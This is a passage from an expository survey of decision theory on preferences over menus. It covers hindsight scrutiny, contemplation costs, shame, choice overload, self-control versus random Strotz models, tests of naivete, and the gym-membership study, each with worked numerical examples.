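A diagnostic report is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The probability of type 1 is 60 percent after a favourable report and 40 percent after an unfavourable one. With only the first two treatments, the physician uses the established one after a favourable report, for an expected 6.4, and the standard one after an unfavourable report, for an expected 5.6, so her average is 6. With perfect hindsight she would get 10 or 6, an average of 8. This is 2 more than she expects from the menu, so the menu is worth 6 − 2K.

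If the experimental treatment is available, she uses it after a favourable report, and the average rises to 6.5. But the hindsight average rises from 8 to 10, so this menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K. If K exceeds 1/3, she prefers to exclude the experimental treatment, even though her patients would do better on average if she had it.

She has no such worry about a treatment that never turns out to be the best. Suppose a compromise treatment is worth 7.5 to type 1 and 5.5 to type 2. She would use it after either report and get 6.5 on average, the same as with the experimental treatment. But one of the first two treatments is better for each type, so the hindsight average stays at 8. The menu is now worth 6.5 − 1.5K, which is more than 6 − 2K for any K.

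Cheung and Wang's conservatism axiom generalises this. Under the axiom, adding an option never makes a menu worse if, in every state of the world, something already on the menu is at least as good. This is weaker than preference for flexibility, under which no added option ever makes a menu worse. The scrutiny model is described exactly by conservatism, the standard axioms and the requirement that an option worse than another in every state rank below it and add nothing when offered alongside it.

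Unlike Sarver's regret, scrutiny also allows a preference for flexibility. The established and standard treatments are worth 5.5 each on their own and 6 − 2K together. If K is below 1/4, the physician prefers to have both, which violates dominance.

An agent may compare her informed choice with the one she would have made without information, rather than with the best choice in hindsight. According to Cheung and Wang, the agent in Pennesi's *Subjective Timing of Information Arrival* (2026) does this. Under Pennesi's corresponding axiom, adding an option never makes a menu worse if that option is no better on its own than something already on the menu. A physician who satisfies the axiom would therefore accept adding the standard treatment to a menu with only the established one, since the two are equally good on average. A physician who fears hindsight would refuse if K were above 1/4. Pennesi's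 axiom does not rule out that adding the compromise treatment makes a menu worse, because that treatment is better on average than either of the others, but conservatism does rule this out.

Cheung and Wang connect their model to a 2019 study of American military medicine by Frakes and Gruber. Active-duty patients at military facilities can't sue for negligent care, and this immunity reduced diagnostic testing by about 22 percent without measurable harm. The model predicts such a drop. A more accurate test raises I(A) but leaves H(A) unchanged, so the physician multiplies its benefit by 1 + K. If a test improves expected results by 1 and costs 1.2, she orders it only if K is above 0.2. Fear of lawsuits could also increase testing in other ways, and Cheung and Wang don't claim that their explanation is the only one.

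They also warn against protecting only doctors who follow a guideline. Such protection would reduce unnecessary testing but make doctors less willing to consider treatments outside the guideline.

Someone who fears scrutiny may want only a shorter record of her options, not fewer options. Suppose a manager can run an old project worth 4 in either of two equally likely markets, or a new one worth 8 in the first market and 0 in the second. Before choosing, she gets a signal about the market that is right three-quarters of the time. Scrutiny reduces her payoff by K if both projects are on the record. Considering both is then worth 5 − K if she must report both. It is worth 5 − K/2 if she can leave the new project out unless she goes ahead with it, which she does half the time. Considering only the old project is worth 4. If K is between 1 and 2, she considers both projects when she can leave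 the new one out, but drops the new one altogether if she must report everything.

### The cost of thinking

The models so far assume that choosing takes no effort. Ortoleva (2013), in *The Price of Flexibility*, models someone who dislikes long menus because she has to think about what to choose. The value of a menu is the value of what it offers minus a cost of thinking.

Suppose the agent who chooses between a and b can work out her taste beforehand, but the effort lowers her utility by 5. If she must do this to choose from {a, b}, that menu is worth 9 − 5 = 4. She would rather have {a}, which is worth 5 and needs no thought.

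But if she is free not to think, she can just take a, so the pair is worth 5 to her and she has no reason to remove b. In *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, Ergin and Sarver (2010) study an agent like this, who decides how much to think once she knows the menu. Such an agent never prefers a smaller menu, however much effort thinking takes.

The effort of thinking therefore explains a preference for commitment only if something prevents the agent from ignoring options. If she can decide to order her usual dish before opening the menu, she doesn't need a shorter one. But she may have to read the whole menu to find the dish she wants, or may feel careless if she orders without considering the others.

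Either way, independence can fail. Suppose thinking is optional and lowers the agent's utility by 3, so that {a, b} is worth 6. She prefers this pair to a single dish worth 5.8. Now suppose she has only an even chance of getting what she orders, and otherwise gets water, which is worth 0. The pair is then worth 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 if she thinks before ordering and 2.5 if she doesn't, while the single dish is worth 2.9. Her preference reverses because thinking lowers her utility by 3 whether or not she gets her order.

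She would rather see how the coin lands before she thinks, because she could then skip the thinking whenever it gave her water. Ergin and Sarver use this preference as their main axiom. Pennesi, in *Costly information acquisition and the temporal resolution of uncertainty*, finds that the preference fully characterises an agent who acquires information at a cost, and that it disappears when there is nothing to decide.

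### Shame

*What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) reports an experiment in which people could divide $10 between themselves and a stranger, or take $9 and leave. If they left, the stranger got nothing and never learned there had been money to divide. Of 40 people, 11 took the $9.

Preferences over the two payoffs alone do not explain this. Someone who wanted as much as possible could have kept the $10, and someone who cared about the stranger could have kept $9 and given away $1. The people who left seem to have wanted to avoid disappointing someone. Almost nobody paid to leave when the stranger would not learn about the division even if they stayed.

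*Ashamed to Be Selfish* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2012) attributes a preference for a smaller menu to shame. In its model, a person chooses a menu in private but expects others to see what she chooses from it. She feels shame if she is less generous than she could have been, and how much she feels depends on her choice and on the fairest option available.

For example, suppose a person values each dollar she keeps at 1 and can either keep all $10 or split it evenly. If keeping everything would cause shame that lowers her payoff by 4, she keeps it and her payoff is 6. If the shame would lower her payoff by 7, she splits the money and her payoff is 5. In both cases she would rather take $9 and leave without having to choose. An observer who saw only the even split might think her generous, although she would have paid $4 to avoid the choice.

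If shame is proportional to how far her choice falls short of the fairest option, the value of a menu has the same form as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, with fairness in place of temptation and the even split in place of the burger. Her ranking of menus therefore satisfies set betweenness, and we can't tell from it whether she avoids an option because it tempts her or because refusing it would look bad. The version of the experiment in which the stranger learned nothing is more informative, since secrecy should remove shame but not temptation.

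### Choice overload

Many people know the claim that too much choice is bad for us from a study of jam. For *When Choice Is Demotivating*, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a grocery shop, displaying either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted 60 percent of passing customers and the smaller one 40 percent. But only 3 percent of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one.

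Later experiments did not consistently find such an effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 results from 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, tried to explain these differences using 99 results. They found that more options are more likely to cause trouble when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, or they intend to choose rather than just browse.

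The two analyses are compatible, because an average near zero can result from harm in some conditions and benefit in others. Neither supports a general rule that people choose less often, or are less satisfied, when they have more options.

This evidence is mostly about choosing from menus rather than between them. Researchers gave people a longer or shorter list and measured whether they bought anything, how satisfied they were, or whether they later wanted to switch. Iyengar and Lepper's customers never chose between a table with 24 jams and one with 6. The closest they came was deciding whether to stop, and more stopped at the larger display. A customer who leaves the table of 24 without buying may still prefer it to the table of 6. To show a preference for commitment, researchers would have to let customers choose a table first. Dana and colleagues' experiment comes closer, since people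 gave up a dollar to avoid a set of options.

Regret is one way to connect the two kinds of evidence. Buturak and Evren (2017), in *Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, define overload as a stronger tendency to take the default option when there are more alternatives. Their agent feels regret about ordinary options, calculated as in Sarver's model, but none about the default. Suppose that buying nothing, the default, is worth 3.5 and that only a and b can cause regret. If only a is on sale, the agent buys it, because it is worth 5. If b is on sale too, regret lowers the value of choosing a to 3, so she buys nothing. Unlike in Sarver's model, regret changes what the agent chooses from the menu.

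Hepburn and Irons (2007), in *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, add regret to three models of search and find that options beyond a certain number make the searcher worse off. Both explanations are less convincing for long menus if, as Petrova and colleagues found, drawing attention to more options weakens regret.

### Comparing the motives

The table shows which axioms hold for each motive. "Yes" means every agent with the motive satisfies the axiom, and "no" means some do not. The two columns about unions are the two halves of set betweenness. Agents with any motive in the table can violate Kreps's axiom.

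Violating an axiom can rule out a motive, but an agent may satisfy the axiom for another reason. For example, a ranking that violates dominance can't come from regret in Sarver's model with a constant K, but one that satisfies dominance may still come from temptation.

| Motive | Larger menu never worse | Union no better than the better menu | Union no worse than the worse menu | Dominance | Independence |
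|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to learn one's taste | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| One temptation, with self-control | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Several temptations at once | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Regret, with constant K | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hindsight scrutiny | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Optional thinking | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Unavoidable thinking | No | No | No | No | No |
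| Shame | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if shame is proportional to the shortfall in fairness |

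## What do later choices add to menu rankings?

Several of these motives can produce the same ranking of menus. To tell them apart, an observer must see what the agent later chooses from the menu and assume something about how those choices relate to the ranking.

The usual assumption is the sophistication axiom introduced earlier, that an option improves a menu only if the agent later chooses it. Lipman and Pesendorfer credit Noor and Kopylov with this way of connecting the two periods. The dieter who feels virtuous for passing up ice cream violates the axiom, because the ice cream improves her menu even though she doesn't choose it.

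*Temptation and Revealed Preference* (Noor 2010) gives a two-way version for pairs. If the agent ranks {a} above {b}, it must rank {a, b} above {b} exactly when it would later choose a and refuse b. For the self-control dieter, {salad, fish} is worth 3 and {fish} is worth 2, so she must order the salad. But {salad, burger} and {burger} are both worth 1, so she must be willing to order the burger.

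As with the one-way axiom, a self-control agent that meets this condition must later maximise u + v, provided that some expected-utility ranking governs its later choices. (Noor's theorem sets aside agents for whom no option ever improves a pair in this way.)

This lets the observer check more than which dish she orders. The dieter's u + v is 4 for salad, 3 for fish and 5 for a burger, so salad is halfway between the other two. At lunchtime she should be indifferent between salad and a coin toss between fish and a burger, even though in the morning she values salad at 4 and the coin toss at 1.5. The observer can work out u and v from her menu ranking before lunch, then offer her that choice at lunch.

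Her orders alone would not reveal u, because they depend only on u + v. We could assign her any u and adjust v to keep the sum the same. For example, a woman with a u of 4, 3 and 5 and no temptations would order the same lunches. Menu rankings do reveal u, but they leave a different question open.

### Two dieters with the same menu ranking

*Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) proves that any ranking that fits the self-control formula could also come from a random Strotz agent, who never resists temptation but doesn't know in advance how strong it will be. This agent's temptation utility is v + Au, where A is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. When A is 0, only v matters, and a higher A brings the later choice closer to what the agent wants in advance.

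When the menu is {salad, fish}, the random dieter compares 4A for salad with 1 + 2A for fish. She eats the salad if A is above 1/2 and the fish if it is below, so the menu is worth (1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 2) = 3 to her. It is also worth 3 to the self-control dieter, who always eats the salad and loses 1 by resisting the fish. If the menu includes a burger, both dieters always eat it, so they value those menus equally too.

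To see why this always works, let F(A) be the highest value of v + Au on a menu. When A rises slightly, F rises at a rate equal to the u of the dish she would eat. The average u of what she eats, as A runs from 0 to 1, is therefore

F(1) − F(0) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

which is the self-control formula. For {salad, fish}, F rises from 1 to 4.

The equivalence also holds when self-control costs rise. In the dessert example with menu-dependent costs, the dieter always ate the healthy dish from {healthy, small}, and the menu was worth 6. Lipman and Pesendorfer point out that such a dieter also has a random counterpart, whose range of A depends on the menu. For this menu, A runs from 0 to 1/2. The random dieter eats the healthy dish when 10A is more than 2 + 5A, which happens a fifth of the time, so the menu is worth (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 5) = 6 to this dieter as well.

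Some Strotz agents have no equivalent self-control model. A Strotz agent who knows exactly what will tempt them can have a discontinuous ranking of menus, which no self-control formula can represent. Dekel and Lipman show that the random self-control model covers exactly those random Strotz agents whose uncertainty about the strength of temptation is smooth enough.

So the observer has to leave the fish on the menu and see what the dieter orders. A single order of fish rules out the self-control dieter. Salad orders make the random dieter less likely only gradually, but if her temptation varies independently from day to day, the chance that she orders ten salads in a row is less than one in a thousand.

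Dekel and Lipman also show that when the two kinds of agent rank menus alike, the random agent's later choices are worse on average. At {salad, fish}, the self-control dieter's lunches have an average u of 4, compared with 3 for the random dieter. In general, the random agent values a menu at the average u of what it will eat. The self-control agent subtracts the disutility of resisting, so it must eat better to value the menu equally. Whenever there is any temptation, the difference is strict for some menu.

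A dieter may also resist the fish on some days and give in on others. Suppose resisting would lower her utility by 4 on a quarter of days and by 2/3 on the rest. On the hard days she eats the fish and gets 2, and on the others she eats the salad and gets 3⅓, which averages to 3, so the menu is again worth 3. We can choose the rest of her temptation utilities so that she ranks every menu as the other two dieters do, yet she eats the fish on a quarter of days.

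All three dieters lose 1 by having fish on the menu. If a dieter eats the fish at a proportion q of lunches, she loses an average of 2q by giving in, so the remaining 1 − 2q must be her average loss from resisting. Her orders therefore show how much of her wish for commitment comes from each loss. If she eats fish more than half the time, none of these models fits, and she probably misjudged herself when she ranked the menus.

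### Beliefs about future tastes

Later choices can also distinguish between agents who value flexibility and rank menus identically. In an earlier example, one agent values a at 10 half the time and b at 8 otherwise, while another values a at 25 a fifth of the time and b at 5 otherwise. The first agent chooses a from {a, b} half the time, and the second does so only a fifth of the time.

Neither menu rankings nor choices alone determine both the probability of each taste and the utilities. An agent who chooses *a* half the time might care a great deal about getting the right option or hardly at all. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, prove that the two kinds of evidence together fit only one set of probabilities and utilities. In the example, the menu ranking gives a weight of 5 to *a* under one taste and 4 to *b* under the other. If the agent chooses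 *a* one time in five, dividing each weight by the probability of its taste gives a utility of 5 ÷ 1/5 = 25 for *a* and 4 ÷ 4/5 = 5 for *b*.

The result depends on two axioms that connect the periods.

- If adding an option improves a menu, the agent must sometimes choose that option. This is the sophistication axiom for someone whose choices vary.
- If the agent sometimes chooses an option, adding it must improve the menu, unless the agent chose it only to break a tie.

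The exception covers ties, such as two identical bowls of soup. A diner may take either bowl, but removing one would not make her worse off. To rule out ties, Ahn and Sarver require that the agent would still sometimes choose the option after any small enough change to it or to the rest of the menu.

The first axiom ensures that every taste the agent plans for occurs, and the second ensures that the agent has planned for every taste that occurs. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini took no position on whether their agent really foresees its future tastes, but an observer with data on later choices can test whether it does.

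But neither axiom compares how often a taste occurs with how often the agent expected it. Suppose an agent thinks a will be worth 10 half the time, but the taste for a occurs only a fifth of the time. Both axioms still hold, and the theorem represents the agent as correctly expecting that taste a fifth of the time and valuing a at 25. The probabilities are therefore the agent's beliefs only if we assume that those beliefs are accurate. An observer could test this assumption with the earlier comparison with money, because someone who valued a at 25 would pay to add it to {$15}, while someone who valued it at 10 would not.

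In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Dean and McNeill (2014) used work contracts to test the connection between the two periods and concluded that the model described it well.

Ahn and Sarver leave temptation out by assuming that extra options never hurt. Their first axiom then amounts to what they call consequentialism, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two menus that lead to the same pattern of choices. The self-control dieter violates this because she eats salad from both {salad} and {salad, fish} but values them at 4 and 3. The random Strotz dieter satisfies it because she cares only about what she will eat.

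An observer can also work without rankings of longer menus, as Masatlioglu and colleagues show in their model of limited willpower. One of their axioms says that removing an option that is better than the chosen one never changes the choice. If a customer takes the mid-size car when an economy car he ranks higher is on offer, the economy car can't have tempted him, so he would still take the mid-size car if the economy car weren't available. But an observer using this approach can't detect the self-control dieter's discomfort at {salad, fish}, because she orders the dish she ranks highest.

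### Choosing from a distance

Noor doubts that a wish for a smaller menu, the main sign of temptation so far, is reliable. His example is a smoker who is too tempted by tomorrow's cigarettes to rule them out today. An observer who relied on this sign would conclude that cigarettes don't tempt her, or even that she thinks smoking is best. Asking her to choose among sets of menus doesn't solve the problem, since a set that leads to cigarettes may be tempting too.

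Noor proposes to look instead at choices whose consequences are far away. The observer asks the agent to choose between two options that will both arrive after t days, then repeats the question with longer and longer delays. As the delay grows, the choices approach a ranking, which Noor takes to be the agent's considered view of what to choose. The agent is tempted when her actual choices depart from that ranking. Noor compares this to asking a smoker how she would feel about her children smoking.

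For the same smoker as before, smoking has u = 1 and v = 5, while not smoking has u = 4 and v = 0. Her ordinary discount factor is 0.9 and her temptation discount factor is 0.6. The table shows how she values each option when she chooses in advance, with the ordinary discount for the delay removed.

| When it happens | Not smoking | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 6 |
| In one day | 4 | 4.33 |
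| In two days | 4 | 3.22 |
| In three days | 4 | 2.48 |

She chooses to smoke today and tomorrow, but not on any later day. As the delay grows, the value of smoking falls towards its u-value of 1. The observer never sees her accept a commitment, but still learns that she would rather not smoke.

Noor also objects that the commitment test needs a moment at which menus do not tempt. In some models with many periods, the agent ranks menus without temptation in the first period, but menus tempt the agent in every later one. Noor asks how anyone could identify a period without temptation, or know that one exists.

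Defenders of the commitment test can grant that it misses some tempted people. A wish to commit may still be good evidence of temptation, even if a refusal is weak evidence against it. Noor's axioms support this, since they imply that an agent who prefers a commitment still prefers it when it starts later. Delay can replace the commitment test, but defenders can also use it to improve the test by offering commitments that start later. This smoker, for example, accepts one that starts in two days.

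Noor acknowledges that his method works only if the agent's circumstances and tastes stay the same. Someone who expects a pay rise may want $100 now rather than $110 next month, but choose the $110 if both payments are a year away. Under Noor's method this reversal would count as evidence of temptation, but she isn't tempted and would see no reason to pay to have the smaller sum removed. In her case, choices between menus are a better test for temptation than choices between distant payments.

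Some unwanted pressures also do not fade with time, such as the one that led people to take $9 and leave rather than divide $10 with a stranger. If the stranger will eventually see the division, the pressure to be generous may be just as strong when the division is a year away. Choices between distant divisions might therefore not reveal this pressure, though the private choice to leave does.

In practice, no observer can follow Noor's sequence of delays to its end. His model allows the agent's ranking of two options to reverse at most once as both are delayed further, so a observed reversal shows which option the agent thinks better. Until then, the observer cannot be sure, because a reversal may still occur at a longer delay.

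### Inferring impatience from timing

Economists often have no menu rankings, only records of when people acted. Some have classified people as procrastinators for finishing a task close to its deadline. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that such records establish little about present bias.

Suppose two people each have to write a report today or tomorrow. The effort it takes varies from day to day, and each person knows only today's effort before deciding.

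- The first person weighs both days equally. The report takes her 1 or 3 units of effort, with equal probability. Waiting costs her 2 on average, so she writes it today if it takes 1.
- The second person gives tomorrow's effort only half its weight. The report takes him 1 or 5 units, with equal probability. Waiting costs him 3 on average, which feels like 1.5, so he also writes it today if it takes 1.

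Suppose two people each write a report today half the time. The first has a good reason to wait, since tomorrow may be easier, while the second is biased towards the present. An observer who can't see how much effort the report takes can't tell which of them is biased.

Heidhues and Strack prove this for any number of days. They assume that each day's payoff from doing the task comes from the same distribution, and that the observer knows exactly how likely the agent is to finish on each day. A quasi-hyperbolic agent who hasn't yet finished then never becomes less likely to do so as the deadline approaches. But with a suitable distribution of payoffs, any pattern in which this likelihood never falls fits any degree of present bias and any ordinary discount factor, whether the agent is sophisticated or fully naive.

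Researchers can get a definite answer by assuming a shape for the payoff distribution, but the answer depends heavily on that shape. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the agent has no present bias (β = 1) and payoffs are uniformly distributed. An analyst who knows the discount factor and the mean and variance of the payoffs, but assumes another common distribution, gets an estimate of β between 0.561 and 0.819. Some of the wrong models fit so closely that an analyst with limited data would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

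Asking what people would pay to be rid of the task, for instance by having someone else file their taxes at once, measures how they value the days they have left. This supplies the menu ranking that the timing lacks. If today is a hard day, the first person would pay up to 2 to avoid the report, and the second would pay only 1.5. Over two days, this still doesn't conclusively distinguish them, because the second person would also pay 2 if his hard days took 7 units of effort instead of 5.

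Longer records help because waiting is valuable to a patient person only if payoffs vary a lot, and the value of waiting must then fall quickly as the chances to act run out. It falls more slowly for someone with present bias. In Heidhues and Strack's example, 5 days of such data give almost no information about β, while 20 days determine it closely if the observer already knows δ.

Their model also bears on the commitment test, because in it a quasi-hyperbolic agent, even a sophisticated one, never wants an earlier deadline as long as payoffs come from the same distribution every day. If doing the task always has a negative payoff, someone with an extra day can do nothing today and tomorrow face the same problem the earlier deadline would have given her today, with every payoff a day later. Students who set themselves early deadlines must therefore either expect their circumstances to change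 or have some other kind of preferences.

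## How can misjudging one's future choices be detected?

A naive dieter ranks menus like someone who isn't tempted by burgers, but she orders like a sophisticated dieter who gives in. To tell whether she has misjudged herself, an observer therefore needs both her ranking and her order, and must check how she ranks the menu against one that offers only what she ordered from it.

Suppose a Strotz dieter, for whom salad is worth 4 and a burger 1, orders the burger from {salad, burger}. She would have had the same lunch from {burger}, so if she expected to order the burger, she was indifferent between the two menus in the morning. If she strictly preferred {salad, burger}, she must have expected to order the salad.

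Ahn, Iijima and colleagues build their definitions on this comparison in *Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019). Sarver, a co-author, states them in the lecture slides *Behavioral Characterizations of Naivete* (2024) as follows, where C(A) is what the agent later chooses from menu A.

- An agent is sophisticated if every menu A is exactly as good as {C(A)}.
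- An agent is naive if every menu A is at least as good as {C(A)}.
- An agent is strictly naive if it is naive but not sophisticated.

The second definition includes sophisticated agents, so of the agents it covers, only the strictly naive ones make mistakes. An agent that ranks a menu below the option it chooses from that menu is too pessimistic about the menu.

The test also detects procrastination. Suppose a student would rather write a report today than in two days, but doesn't write it today because she prefers to keep the choice between writing it tomorrow and writing it in two days. If she puts it off again tomorrow, she will have ranked that menu above the option she chose from it.

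### Degrees of naivete

Let v̂ be the temptation utility that a Strotz agent expects to have, and v the one it will have. The agent is naive exactly when v̂ is, after rescaling, a weighted average of u and v. (The exception is an agent whose v is the reverse of u. It always chooses the worst option, so no belief could be too pessimistic.)

When u and v both rank one option above another, the agent will choose the higher-ranked one, and a naive agent must expect this. So v̂ can't reverse a ranking that u and v share, and only weighted averages of u and v meet that condition.

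Suppose the dieter's v̂ is halfway between her u and v, so v̂ is 2 for salad, 1.5 for fish and 2.5 for a burger. She correctly expects to give in to a burger but wrongly expects to choose salad over fish. She therefore values {salad, fish} at 4 and then eats the fish, which is worth 2. Someone who expects to crave sweets but gives in to salty snacks has also misjudged herself, but isn't naive in this sense.

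Suppose an agent with quasi-hyperbolic discounting believes its own β is β̂. A weighted average of u and v then has β̂ = α + (1 − α)β for some α between 0 and 1, so the agent is naive exactly when β̂ ≥ β.

Sarver gives an example in which the gap β̂ − β is a misleading measure of naivete. Two savers each have 1 to spend now or later. In advance, they can lock it away at 2 percent interest or keep it in an open account that pays 3 percent. The first saver has a β of 0 and a β̂ of 0.9, and the second has a β of 0.9 and a β̂ of 0.98.

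- The first saver expects to spend the money, since 0.9 × 1.03 is less than 1. She locks it away and gets 1.02.
- The second expects to save, since 0.98 × 1.03 is more than 1. She keeps the open account, but then spends the money, because 0.9 × 1.03 is less than 1. She gets 1.

The first saver has the larger gap but makes the better decision. If the open account paid 12 percent, both would choose it, but only the second would actually save and so do better.

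Ahn and his co-authors instead call agent 1 more naive than agent 2 if agent 1 turns down every beneficial commitment that agent 2 turns down. A commitment is beneficial if it is better than what the agent would choose from the menu it keeps. If the two agents discount alike apart from β, agent 1 is more naive exactly when

β̂₁ ≥ β̂₂ ≥ β₂ ≥ β₁,

or when agent 2 is sophisticated. The two savers fail this condition in both directions, so neither is more naive than the other.

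### When later choices vary

If the dieter orders salad on some days and the burger on others, the observer should compare the menu with a lottery that gives each dish as often as she orders it. *Anticipating preference reversals* (Le Yaouanq, 2015) turns this comparison into a measurement. The experimenter looks for the probability κ* at which the dieter is indifferent between the menu {salad, burger} and a commitment to a lottery that gives salad with probability κ* and a burger otherwise. If κ* is 0.7 and she orders salad 40 percent of the time, she overestimates her chance of resisting the burger by 0.3. She values the menu at 3.1 in advance but gets an average of 2.2 from it.

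A fully naive dieter has a κ* of 1. If she is only partly naive, her κ* lies between her true frequency and 1, so she accepts some beneficial commitments and turns down others.

Le Yaouanq tried the method on memory. Participants could win a prize on each of ten days if they remembered to log in to a website. Beforehand, he found what probability of winning without having to log in each participant considered equally good. He classed 56 percent as naive, 29 percent as sophisticated and 15 percent as pessimistic. Most participants were partly aware of how often they forget. He acknowledges that forgetting is not temptation, but studying it avoids a problem with temptation studies, where someone who isn't sure what she will want has a good reason to keep a menu open and can look naive for doing so. That problem doesn't arise here because nobody benefits from forgetting a prize.

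When choices are random, a person can also overrate her menu by more than someone else without being more naive by the commitment definition. This can't happen when choices are certain. Suppose one dieter expects to resist temptation 50 percent of the time and resists 20 percent of the time, while another expects 90 percent and manages 80 percent. The first overrates her menu by more. But only the second turns down a lottery that gives salad 85 percent of the time, even though it would be better than her actual 80 percent. The first is therefore not more naive by the commitment definition.

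### When resistance is costly

These tests assume that unchosen options don't affect the agent. The self-control dieter ranks {salad, fish} below {salad} even though she knows she will order salad from either menu, so the test would wrongly classify her as pessimistic.

In *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control* (2020), Ahn, Iijima and Sarver therefore look at how adding an option changes the way an agent ranks a menu. Their sophisticated agent meets Noor's two-way condition for pairs. If it ranks {a} above {b}, it ranks {a, b} above {b} exactly when it will later choose a from the pair. If their naive agent ranks {a} above {b}, it also ranks {a, b} above {b} whenever it will choose a, but it may do the same when it will choose b.

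Suppose the self-control dieter expects temptation to be half as strong as it will be. She expects to order the salad from {salad, burger} at a self-control cost of 2, so she values that menu at 2 and {burger} at 1. But at lunch she orders the burger. The new test detects her mistake. She also values {salad, fish} at 3.5 and orders the salad from it. The old test would classify her as optimistic about {salad, burger} and pessimistic about {salad, fish}.

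For self-control agents, the theorem has the same form, with u + v̂ and u + v replacing v̂ and v. It concerns what the agent expects to choose, so an agent may overestimate how many options will tempt it and still be naive about its choices.

No definition of misjudgment works if an agent may both have self-control and choose at random. The random Strotz dieter and the self-control dieter rank all menus alike, but the random Strotz dieter expects to order salad from {salad, fish} half the time, while the self-control dieter expects to order it every time. If both order it half the time, only the self-control dieter has misjudged herself, but the observer has the same data for both.

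### Naivete over many periods

The Strotz model has discontinuities that make it hard to use over an infinite horizon. Self-control removes them, so Ahn, Iijima and Sarver can add mistaken beliefs to the repeated model of saving. As before, σ is the strength of temptation, and hats mark what the agent expects of its later self:

- U(c, z) = u(c) + δŴ(z)
- V(c, z) = σ[u(c) + βδŴ(z)]
- V̂(c, z) = σ̂[u(c) + β̂δŴ(z)]
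- Ŵ(x) = max [U(c, z) + V̂(c, z)] − max V̂(c, z)

Today the agent maximises U + V, but it expects to maximise U + V̂ from tomorrow on. When it chooses between fixed plans, it multiplies the value of everything after today by (1 + σβ)/(1 + σ). It is naive exactly when the multiplier it expects is at least as high as the true one:

(1 + σ̂β̂)/(1 + σ̂) ≥ (1 + σβ)/(1 + σ).

If β is 0.5 and σ is 1, the true multiplier is 0.75. An agent that expects a β of 0.4 and a σ of 0.25 is too pessimistic about β but naive overall, because it expects a multiplier of 0.88.

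Naivete doesn't always make people save less. In a standard saving problem with logarithmic utility, changing β̂ doesn't affect spending. With other common utility functions, a higher β̂ can raise or lower spending, much as a higher interest rate can. Ahn and colleagues note that in this problem, an observer can't tell from spending and saving alone whether someone is naive. The observer also needs to see whether she accepts commitments.

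### Self-deception and guilt

A person may value an option she won't use without having a false belief about it. Lipman and Pesendorfer present a model by Kopylov that adds a term to the self-control formula:

W(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y) + κ max u(z),

where x, y and z range over the options in A, and κ is greater than −1. (This κ has nothing to do with Le Yaouanq's.) The later choice still maximises u + v, so the dieter orders the burger from {salad, burger} whatever κ is.

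| Menu | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| {salad, burger} | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| {burger} | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If κ is positive, she likes having the salad available even though she never orders it. Lipman and Pesendorfer read this as self-deception, since she ranks menus as if she might choose the salad. If κ is negative, she would rather go somewhere that serves only burgers, because passing up the salad makes her feel guilty.

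Self-deception can also make her refuse a commitment. Suppose that in advance she prefers $110 later to $100 sooner, but when the time comes she will take the $100. If κ is above 1, she would rather keep the choice between the two than commit to $105 later.

Her ranking of {salad, burger} above {burger} also looks like naivete, and Lipman and Pesendorfer accept naivete as another description of it. But in Kopylov's model, an unused option can improve a menu only if it ranks highest on that menu by u. Suppose a gym member thinks ten visits a month would be ideal, expects to make five and makes none. If she would pay to add the option of five visits to a menu of none or ten, partial naivete can explain her choice, unlike Kopylov's model.

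### Paying not to go to the gym

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. An unsubsidised monthly contract at two of the clubs cost at least $70 and allowed unlimited visits, while a ten-visit pass cost $100. Members on this contract averaged 4.36 visits a month in their first six months, at $17.27 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have paid less for the same visits with passes.

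Monthly members could cancel at any time, but on average 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187. They were also 17 percent more likely to be enrolled after 14 months than people who had signed up for a year, whose contracts ended unless they renewed.

The table summarises DellaVigna and Malmendier's judgement of which explanations fit.

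| Explanation | Choosing the flat fee | Forecasting too many visits | Cancelling late | Staying longer on the monthly contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting a commitment to exercise | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disliking payment per visit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Forgetting to cancel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure from sales staff | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overrating future self-control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
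| Overrating future efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Faulty records are an unlikely explanation, because while members exercised, staff swiped their cards. Extra benefits are also unlikely to explain the result, because the only one was the right to rent an overnight locker, and the result is the same without the members who rented one.

The evidence against sales pressure as an explanation is weaker, because it depends mainly on the forecasts. These came from 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, who expected to make an average of 9.5 visits in the next month. The average at the New England clubs was 4.17, but nobody checked how often the people in the mall went. When asked to imagine making five visits a month, 18 of the 48 still chose a $70 contract over passes, so some people may just like flat fees.

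The data also can't separate the last two explanations. A member who wrongly expects to have more free time next month will overestimate her attendance, and so will one who overestimates her willpower. The late cancellations are strong evidence that people misjudged what they would do, but not that temptation was the reason.

### Too little commitment, or too weak

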